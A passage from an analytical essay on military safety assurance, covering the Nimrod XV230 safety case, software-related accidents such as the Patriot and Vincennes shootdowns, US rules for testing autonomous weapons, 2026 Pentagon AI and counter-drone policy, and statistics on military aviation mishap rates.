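BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, did the first two phases of the work. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, it left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", among them Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air pipe. A reader who checked five hazards at random would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one still open. At meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's Nimrod team had put a fairly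 junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the defence company hired as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them.

The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and graded H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had rated an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action. As with the Osprey, a potentially fatal hazard did not get more attention because it had a low probability score.

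Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But for most of those years it had flown without the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. The duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, an incident he called a missed "wake up call". The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, and the Nimrod's replacement was late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

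### How to check a safety argument

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the crews and mechanics, who would almost certainly have corrected the claim about when the hot-air pipe was in use. But the manufacturer usually knows the design best, and the ministry's own team made the final misjudgement about H73, so bringing the work in-house does not guarantee a sound argument. It probably matters more whether someone who does not need the project to finish can refuse to approve it. SUBSAFE's technical authority can refuse, and must justify any exception it allows. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but its sign-off provided no check because nobody there had read the documents.

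A reviewer can test whether a safety case rests on evidence by tracing one claim to the hardware. On the Nimrod, somebody could have opened the bay and looked for the fire suppression system. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned about diagrams with a box stating that all hazards are under control and referring the reader to a hazard log. The log may show that the hazards are less clearly under control.

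Kelly also pointed out that writing a safety case and criticising one take different skills, and that organisations often lack the second. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start with what could go wrong instead of trying to show that a system is safe. SUBSAFE is stricter about paperwork than about looking for what could go wrong. Its auditors mainly check compliance, so a flaw in an approved design could pass with perfect records. The Nimrod's hot-air pipe might also have passed such an audit if the technical authority had accepted the original design.

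### The Military Aviation Authority

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary announced a new regulator for military flying (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). This regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, now regulates every aircraft on the military register, including those that contractors fly. It is part of the Ministry of Defence, so the ministry still both creates and regulates the risk, but the authority is separate from the organisations that buy and operate aircraft.

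Named officers called duty holders are personally responsible for keeping risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Once an aircraft is in military service, the safety case belongs to an operating duty holder in the command that flies it. This puts the decision to accept risk closer to the people exposed to it than in the American system, where acquisition officials make that decision. A duty holder may still knowingly accept more risk to get more out of an aircraft, but must show how that changes the argument in the safety case.

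The Military Aviation Authority expects work on a safety case to begin while a new aircraft is still a concept, when changing the design is cheap, and to continue until disposal. It kept the name "safety case" and refuses to issue a template, for fear that people would fill it in without thinking. These reforms have not entirely ended the old habits. In its manual, the authority reports that its auditors found safety cases poorly understood, especially during the purchase of new aircraft, and that too many were collections of documents with no argument connecting them. Fixing the resulting problems after an aircraft entered service often meant restricting how crews could use it.

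## Testing software and autonomous weapons before use

The Nimrod probably caught fire with every part working as designed, and software accidents often happen the same way. Software has no parts that crack or leak, but it carries out its instructions even in situations its programmers did not consider. Investigators can therefore conclude that the software worked perfectly and blame the crew, as the US Navy did after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017.

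Testing software on randomly chosen cases can miss a rare but dangerous fault. A hypothetical air defence computer classes an object as a missile if it flies fast, descends towards the radar and does not answer a coded radio query. On one flight in 10,000, a friendly aircraft with a broken radio meets all three conditions. If testers try the software on 1,000 random flights, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will miss the problem. Repeating those flights would not help, because the software would give the same answers. The testers would need about 30,000 different flights for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous case, and wartime flights may not resemble the ones they chose. A pilot or radar operator reviewing the three conditions might spot the danger in an afternoon.

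### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that militaries usually consult the people who will use their software too late. Most American military software has come from "waterfall" projects, in which officials and a contractor first settle the requirements, then design, write, test and deliver the software. Users get a say only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects such projects to produce confusing displays and controls, to miss hazards that depend on how crews actually use a system, and to leave known faults uncorrected. The alternative is iterative development, in which programmers give users an early version, watch what goes wrong and revise it.

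Ding tested the theory on three accidents that other scholars had explained by complex software or poor training, so the cases favored the two older schools. He used declassified documents, an archived online forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials. In each case he looked for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that better training could not have fixed. He also asked whether decisions made during development had created the complexity or the unprepared crews that the older schools blame. His fourth case was software that the Air Force had built iteratively. All four cases are American, partly because he could get interviews and records there.

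### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can engage them automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Ding counts these three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

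The Patriot was bad at telling friendly aircraft from enemies. It relied on a system that sends aircraft a coded query and treats the right reply as proof that they are friendly. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that this system had performed poorly and that the fault had already shown up in training exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Pilots knew about the problem and feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Army did not correct this or cover it in crew training.

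Perrow's normal accident theory explains part of what happened. The Patriot was very complex, and a British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. In the F/A-18C case, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to foresee this. But false tracks played no part in the other two incidents, and most of the identification faults were well known, so the theory, which is about surprises, doesn't cover them.

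High reliability theorists can point out that the crews were inexperienced and trusted the automation too much. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over firing. But even a more experienced crew would have had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the screen would still have shown the wrong identification.

Ding traces the losses to how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, had upgraded the software since 1985. The new automatic modes were unreliable in unusual situations and depended on soldiers to step in, but nobody tested whether soldiers could until it was too late to change the design. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years studying Patriot crews, recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. He says the Army fielded it because it had already spent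 the money. After the 2003 losses, his laboratory began studying the crews' vigilance and ended by warning against blaming them too much.

The Patriot evidence also suggests a limit to Ding's remedy. Iterative development makes a fault cheaper to correct, but somebody still has to decide to spend the money. Exercises, trials and pilots had all revealed dangerous faults in the Patriot before the war, so the Army had feedback from users, but nobody had to act on it. The Osprey office had the same problem with the aircraft's clutch.

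### Two ships and an airlift

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner's altitude as it climbed, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. The display gave the aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper, while the ship fought Iranian speedboats.

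Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He says he argued for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s and lost. By his account, the Navy discussed the software requirements at only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. Later tests at sea were so predictable that crews could work out roughly where and when an attack would come. Jaffe is not a neutral source, but federal auditors also listed many limitations in the Aegis tests, based on interviews they had finished about three months before the shootdown. The Navy's 153-page investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

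A rival explanation fits Perrow's view better. Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's original track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up that number would have seen accurate data for the American aircraft, which really was descending. Ding replies that the designers should have anticipated this and made the system alert operators when a track number changed.

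On 21 August 2017, the McCain turned suddenly near Singapore and struck the tanker, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to its backup mode, which let crew members at different stations take over the steering. They lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of throttles that sailors could feel moving, and federal accident investigators concluded that this design made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists about the design.

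The crew was also exhausted and badly trained, as high reliability theorists would expect. But these theorists value experienced people who know when to bypass a procedure, and in this case bypassing one removed safeguards. The captain had grown used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. After the collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers and surveyed crews across the fleet, which it could have done before it bought the touch screens. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles.

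| Accident | What normal accident theory explains | What high reliability theory explains | What Ding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A track number that may have moved to another aircraft | Operators with little experience of Aegis under stress | A display with no climb-or-descent indicator, designed with little Navy input |
| Patriot, 2003 | False missile tracks in one of three incidents | Inexperienced crews who trusted the automation | Identification faults that people knew about before the war |
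| McCain, 2017 | Needlessly complex controls in crowded waters | A tired and poorly trained crew | Touch screens designed without advice from sailors or specialists |

Ding's fourth case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its software unit, to schedule flights for more than 120,000 people. The unit had developed the software in short cycles with the people who used it. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours while talking to users in the air operations centre. But this was a single 17-day operation, and Ding notes that a mistake would probably have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker or forced one to land somewhere unwelcoming. He doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command systems.

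Three accidents and one success cannot show how much the development method matters. If most military software came from waterfall projects, including most of the software that never hurt anyone, then finding a waterfall project behind each accident is weak evidence that the method caused it. Accident rates under both methods would settle the question, but Ding does not have them. The cases do show that people could have removed several of the hazards years earlier, and that dismissing a captain does not fix the same screens on other ships.

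### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets American rules for testing autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department does not require a person to approve each attack.

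Testers must check that a weapon behaves as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Clearer controls might have helped on the Vincennes. Designers must also follow the general system safety standard, which requires the most thorough checks for software that acts with no chance of outside intervention.

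The department sets no maximum rate of unintended attacks. It asks programmes to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean a weapon should never engage a target. The always/never problem is therefore as unresolved for autonomous weapons as for other weapons.

After the first round of operational tests, programmes must check that later changes have not weakened a critical safety feature. Testers describe the weapon by its operating states, such as waiting, searching and attacking, and the possible transitions between them. A new state needs its own tests. If a change adds a transition, such as one from searching to attacking that skips a check of the weapon's location, the whole weapon may need retesting. Ten states allow up to 90 transitions, and 20 allow up to 380. This approach suits conventional software better than a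 machine-learning model, which can behave differently after retraining without gaining any state that testers could list.

Programmes must also watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment, because even an unmodified weapon can become unsafe when forces use it somewhere new or the enemy changes tactics.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research and engineering before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that the tests were realistic. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if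 its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opposition differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people. The Patriot, and Aegis in its defensive role, would probably be exempt, though the department would still have to test them. These systems were involved in two of Ding's three accidents.

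The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, but it has no time limit and the department does not have to announce it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to this secrecy. It quotes a department spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the department created the review, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In January 2023 an official would not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review is strict or whether programmes have mostly avoided needing it.

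### Recent trials and the independent test office

Two accidents during drone boat trials in 2025 showed why realistic testing matters. Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy trial off California and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

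In another Navy exercise that year, more than a dozen drone boats rejected their commands and shut down as a precaution, according to the Wall Street Journal. This left them drifting in the way of other vessels. Automatic shutdown is a useful safeguard only if stopping is safe, which it may not be among moving ships.

Trials are meant to find such faults, and nobody died in these three accidents. Without knowing how many hours the boats ran, we cannot calculate an accident rate or say whether the boats are getting safer. But all three accidents involved the connections between machines, software and crews, where Ding would expect trouble, and tests of a single boat or program could easily have missed the faults.

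The directive gives much of the responsibility for realistic testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes that buy weapons. The office sets standards for operational tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what retesting a software change requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Some of the work may have been duplicated, but the services want to field the weapons they test, and an independent office with half the staff can check fewer of their claims.

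### Speed and assurance in the policy of 2026

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what people intend. He also does not estimate either risk or distinguish between an assistant that drafts reports and software that helps choose targets, though his comparison could easily be right for the first and wrong for the second.

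Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Supporting an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so testers would have to run 100 a day to finish in that time. They could do that in simulation but not with live weapons, and they would have to start again with each new model. The testing rules for autonomous weapons remain in force, but the 30-day goal will put pressure on anyone who has to apply them.

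The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in a list of areas that includes "test and evaluation and certification". It is unclear whether Hegseth wants to remove obstacles to testing or considers testing an obstacle. The second reading seems more likely, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the system safety standard, but both are department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of them.

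Parts of the strategy resemble Ding's recommendations. Hegseth wants small teams to put AI in operators' hands, collect their comments within days and send out corrections quickly. That could have improved the McCain's touch screens. But Ding wants users involved before the design is settled, and his one example of success was a scheduling program, whereas a fault in a weapon may first be discovered when it shoots down a friendly aircraft.

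President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay, but it sets a standard for them. AI for national security must be:

- reliable, meaning that it performs as required under given conditions;
- robust, meaning that it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use;
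- steerable, meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives;
- controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and correct it.

Robustness is the most relevant of these to accidents in which nothing breaks, and the hardest to test, because testers can't list every unintended circumstance. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the standard is only as useful as the methods for checking whether systems meet it. Trump gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The memorandum contains no numerical thresholds.

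Trump also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

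CSIS wants the revision to treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Vincennes incident supports that proposal, because the crew decided to fire based on what they read on a screen.

The department is reorganising without waiting for the new directive. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on writing military software with AI took effect on 8 September. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September, and according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), an internal memo set deadlines for that work exactly two months later. Faster programming means more changes to retest, and the test office has half its former staff.

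### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of saying no

Safety approval has changed most clearly for weapons that bring down drones. After a series of drone flights over American bases, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 telling officials to treat delay in approving these weapons as an operational risk. A joint counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

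*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarises the other changes. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate the risk is low or manageable. If they have not decided within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office. Anyone who refuses a request must send the task force a written explanation.

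Much of this is sensible. If the Army has already examined a jammer, the Air Force gains little from examining it again for the same use, and a common list of hazards could spread warnings that the Osprey office did not share widely enough. But deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. A software update that looks minor may change how a weapon behaves, and a weapon that is safe at a desert base may be dangerous beside an airport. Under the new rule, a service that wants another review must first identify a new risk, even though one purpose of a review is to find new risks.

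Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, directs officials to record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also removes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a department lawyer and requires completed legal reviews to go through the task force's own legal adviser. The department did not explain the changes.

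Recording the harm from delay corrects a real bias, because mishap figures don't include a drone attack on a base whose defences are still awaiting approval. But officials apparently don't have to write a similar record of the risk of approving a weapon quickly, beyond the ordinary risk acceptance. This will make it easier for them to approve weapons, much as the shipyard found it easier to stop testing the Thresher's pipe joints when testing was not allowed to delay the ship.

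The danger also extends beyond the bases, because these weapons operate in airspace that airliners use. Shepardson (2026), in *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration has approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate their deployment. In November the Pentagon, the Transportation Department and other agencies agreed to evaluate the technology and deploy it quickly while protecting aviation. This gives a civilian agency a part in the decision, which is useful when the military's own reviewers have to justify every refusal to a task force whose purpose is to deploy the weapons.

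## Counting accidents in training and operations

Once a weapon is in service, a military can count its accidents instead of predicting them. The best figures are for aircraft, because crews log every flight hour and crashes are hard to hide. A service's accident rate can still change by half depending on what the service counts.

### How the rate works

The damage threshold for a Class A mishap, the gravest kind, is $2.5 million. Class B starts at $600,000 and Class C at $60,000, and less serious injuries also qualify for these two classes. For aircraft, a service divides the number of mishaps by the hours flown:

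$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{mishaps}}{\text{flight hours}} \times 100{,}000$$

According to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025), Army crews had 15 Class A flight mishaps in 790,598 flight hours in fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. That is 1.90 per 100,000 hours. The Army also had two Class A aviation accidents on the ground, which it leaves out of the rate. Including them would raise the rate to 2.15.

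The Naval Safety Command (2026) publishes one rate for all Class A aviation mishaps and another for flight mishaps in crewed aircraft. By 25 August 2026, the Navy had counted 14 Class A aviation mishaps that fiscal year, a rate of 2.12. Nine were flight mishaps in crewed aircraft, a rate of 1.36. The other five happened on the ground or involved drones.

The damage threshold also affects accident counts. The magazine Flying reported that naval accidents were reaching Class A more often partly because aircraft parts had become more expensive. Three of the Navy's nine flight mishaps were engine fires after which the crew landed safely. Each of these counts as one mishap, as do the July helicopter crash that killed an aviator and the May mid-air collision that destroyed two jets.

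Military services leave losses to enemy action out of their accident figures, but war still affects the count. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that four of the 14 naval aviation mishaps initially counted for fiscal 2025 appeared to be related to combat operations.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how the department separates accidents from combat losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists three F-15E fighters destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait in March and one destroyed over Iran in April. Under the department's rules, the first three are accidents and the fourth, if Iranian fire brought it down, is not. A KC-135 tanker also crashed in Iraq on 12 March, killing all six people on board. U.S. Central Command's *Six Confirmed Deceased in Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026)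 ruled out both hostile and friendly fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Four Airmen Confirmed Dead in KC-135 Crash* reports that people familiar with the matter believed the plane had collided with another tanker. Iranian strikes had killed seven Americans by then, so this accident caused six of the first 13 American deaths in the war.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said in the Washington Examiner's *Air Force’s ‘NASCAR pit crews’ forced into overdrive by Iran war* that only two crewed combat aircraft had been lost to combat over Iran. Four crewed aircraft had been lost to friendly fire and the tanker crash.

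Services also revise their counts when they reclassify an event or learn what repairs will cost. The Naval Safety Command (2025) first reported 14 Navy aviation mishaps for fiscal 2025 and later reduced the figure to 12. It also raised the previous year's count from eight to nine. Together, these revisions reduced the year-on-year increase from 75 per cent to about 33 per cent.

### From 1947 to 2026

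In 1947 the US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours. In recent years its Class A rate has been below two. The definition of a major accident has changed since 1947, but not nearly enough to explain the drop. The Army says the most recent steady decline in its own rate began in 2006 and ended with a record low of 0.50 in fiscal 2022.

The rate for all services then rose from 1.30 in fiscal 2020 to 2.02 in fiscal 2024, according to *Warren Releases New Pentagon Data on Military Aviation Accidents* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, November 2025). The 2024 figure covers only the ten months to 31 July (Toropin and Kessler, *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*, 2025). The rates for each service come from the Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren demands answers after uptick in lethal military aircraft crashes*.

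| Service | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, fiscal 2020 | First ten months of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 1.33 | 3.91 |
| Army | 0.76 | 2.02 |
| Air Force | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| Navy | 1.12 | 1.76 |
| All services | 1.30 | 2.02 |

Over the whole period, these accidents killed 90 service members and civilian employees, destroyed 89 aircraft and cost $9.4 billion. In the ten months of 2024, they killed 25 people and destroyed 14 aircraft. Compared with the previous four years, almost twice as many people died per month, but slightly fewer aircraft were destroyed. Part of the rise in the rate must therefore have come from accidents that damaged aircraft without destroying them.

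The naval figures in the table are doubtful. At the Marine Corps' recent level of flying, a rate of 3.91 over ten months would mean about seven mishaps, but the Naval Safety Command lists three for all of fiscal 2024, the same as in 2020. The Navy's rate would mean about 11, but the command lists nine. Incomplete flight-hour data or later revisions might explain the differences. Either way, the near-tripling of the Marine Corps' rate, which got the most attention, may not have happened.

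Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* compiled complete counts for all the services. There were 54 Class A aviation mishaps in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The Air Force had its fewest in a decade. But 2025 included the January collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner over Washington, which killed 67 people. Before the full count was out, Toropin and Kessler suggested that the worsening trend might be continuing.

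The Navy finished fiscal 2026 with 16 aviation mishaps, the most since it had 17 in 2014, according to Walsh (2026), in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*. The Marine Corps had six, one more than the year before. The Air Force had 11 by late May and its lowest rate of the decade so far. By the end of July, the total for all branches had already passed the 2025 total, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*. No final figure seems to be available yet for the Air Force, the Army or the services combined.

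### How much of this is luck

Serious accidents are rare, so the yearly count can vary a good deal even when the risk of flying stays the same. If accidents happen independently, the standard error of a yearly count is roughly its square root. The difference between 54 and 39 is 15, with a standard error of √(54 + 39), or about 9.6. With equal flying in both years, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12 per cent of the time. The improvement in 2025 may be real, but two yearly totals aren't enough to show it.

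The Army's bad year is much harder to attribute to chance. Its rate averaged 0.84 over the previous five years. At that rate, the expected number of flight mishaps in the hours it flew in 2024 would be between six and seven, and the probability of 15 or more would be about 1 in 300.

The Navy's mishap rate charts have upper and lower limits based on its record from 2016 to 2020, and it treats a rate outside them as a sign that something has probably changed. In fiscal 2025 its flight mishap rate was just above the upper limit. The pseudonymous naval blogger CDR Salamander, in *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, thought trouble with particular types of aircraft was a likelier explanation than a problem across the whole service. The high rate could also be due to chance. Navy crews averaged 7.4 flight mishaps a year from 2016 to 2020, and at that average, 11 or more would occur in about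 one year in eight.

The 16 mishaps of 2026 are stronger evidence. At the Navy's ten-year average rate, that year's flying would have produced nine or ten mishaps, and the chance of 16 or more would have been about 4 per cent. But the chance of at least one year that bad in ten is roughly one in three.

Figures for a single type of aircraft are even less certain. *US Army attack helicopters crashing at historically high rate amid mechanical issues* (Winkie, 2026) reports five major accidents in about 80,000 hours of Apache flying in fiscal 2026, a rate of 6.24 per 100,000 hours. With so few accidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15.

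### Cars, ships and physical training

Most American service members who die in accidents die off duty. Military Times' *US Navy reported 61 accidental deaths in fiscal 2025* (2026) attributes 46 of the 61 deaths to off-duty vehicle accidents, 30 of them on motorcycles and similar vehicles. The Naval Safety Command's figures for 2016 to 2025 follow the same pattern.

| Accidental deaths, fiscal 2016 to 2025 | Navy | Marine Corps |
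|---|---|---|
| On duty | 92 | 129 |
| Of these, in physical training | 13 | 26 |
| Off duty | 405 | 341 |
| Of these, in private vehicle accidents | 329 | 281 |

One accident can account for much of a year's death toll. In 2017, the Navy's worst year for on-duty deaths, 20 sailors died, half of them in the McCain collision. Serious ship accidents have since become more common, with 11 in fiscal 2026 compared with an average of about six a year in the previous decade. The Navy counts ship accidents per 100 ships and vehicle accidents per 100,000 people, so neither rate is directly comparable with the rate for flying.

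Accidents caused 31.9 per cent of US military deaths from 2006 to 2018, and enemy action caused 16.3 per cent. CNN's *More US troops die during training than in combat operations* based its title on these figures, and news reports often make the same claim. But the accident figure also includes deaths outside training, such as motorcycle crashes and drownings on leave.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022) reports that accidents killed 6,198 service members in those years, while 3,631 died in action or of their wounds. In the Navy and Marine Corps, 23 per cent of accidental deaths occur on duty. If that share held for all the services, on-duty accidents killed about 1,400 people over the 16 years, well under half the number killed in combat. The Army's share may be higher, since many of its soldiers were driving and flying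 in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it would have to be much higher for the claim to be true.

The answer also depends on the period. Accidents killed 301 service members in 2021, about 70 of them on duty if the same share applies. War-zone operations accounted for about 2 per cent of that year's 1,009 deaths from all causes, or around 20. On-duty accidents therefore kill more American troops than combat does in quiet years, and far fewer during a large war. Training deaths are fewer still, because not all on-duty accidents happen in training.

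Britain counts training deaths separately. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in 2016 that 135 members of the armed forces had died in training and exercises since the start of 2000, or about eight a year. By comparison, hostile action killed more than 500 British troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. China and Russia do not appear to publish comparable figures. Outsiders can count the crashes reported in the news, but they cannot calculate an accident rate without knowing the hours flown.

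The US Helicopter Safety Team, USHST (2025), estimates that American civil helicopters had 3.14 accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2025. The Army's Class A rate was lower, at 1.90 in 2024, its worst year since 2007, but the civil figure includes accidents too minor for Class A. Fatal accidents are easier to compare, and the civil rate for those was 0.66. Soldiers died in Army aircraft in three separate months of 2024, so the Army had at least three fatal accidents, a rate of at least 0.38. Five fatal accidents would have put the Army about level with civil helicopters.

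Airlines are far safer than either. John Nance, a former military pilot quoted by Toropin and Kessler, argues that military aircraft commanders face much more uncertainty than airline pilots and often have to decide on the spur of the moment.

### Is an observed rate a tolerated rate?

The department sets no common limit on aircraft losses, so the public can judge what leaders tolerate only from their statements and actions. The Army's safety centre describes a Class A flight rate below 1.00 as "the standard for us all". At the Army's 2024 level of flying, that allows seven serious accidents a year. The standard appears to be based on the Army's recent record, since its average for the five years before 2024 was 0.84. The centre's assessment does not require anyone to stop flying when the rate goes above 1.00.

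Military leaders respond when accidents increase. More than a dozen Army aviators died in the first half of fiscal 2023, and that April the Army grounded its aircraft for a safety review, according to a Fox News article reposted by Whole Country News (2025). The next year was worse, and in April 2024 the Army ordered extra safety training. The accident rate for the rest of the year was 0.86.

That works out at about three accidents in 350,000 hours, compared with 12 in the first 440,000. If the risk of an accident had been constant all year, the chance of so few in the later period would have been about 5 per cent. The training may have helped, but commanders order such measures after unusually bad runs, when the rate would probably fall anyway.

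Other responses were less drastic. In 2025, when the Navy's flight mishap rate reached an 11-year high, the commander of its air forces said he was pushing to reduce it (Everstine 2025, *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). The Pentagon created a task force on aviation mishaps in January 2026, after the total number of mishaps had already fallen from its 2024 peak.

The Army's handling of the Apache in August 2026 is better evidence of the risk it tolerates. Two soldiers died in a crash in Texas on 12 August, and two days later ABC News' *Army temporarily grounds all Apache helicopter flights after fatal crash* (2026) reported that the Army had grounded the fleet. Winkie describes a narrower grounding that stopped routine training flights but exempted units deployed to the Middle East. Flights resumed within about a week, before the Army had announced what caused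 the crash. An official did say that a known transmission fault was not a factor, Novelly (2026) reports in *Army's Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week*.

The exemption suggests that commanders will accept a risk near a war that they will refuse at home, at least for a few days. The limits on nuclear weapons in the 1950s similarly loosened as a weapon came closer to use.

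Leaders also tolerate far more accidents in aircraft with nobody on board. In fiscal 2024 the Army's RQ-7B drones had 13 Class B and C flight mishaps in 10,541 hours, or 123 per 100,000 hours. Crewed Army aircraft had 8.22 per 100,000 hours in Classes A to C combined, one-fifteenth the drones' rate. A force has little reason to spend heavily on preventing the loss of a cheap drone that carries no pilot.

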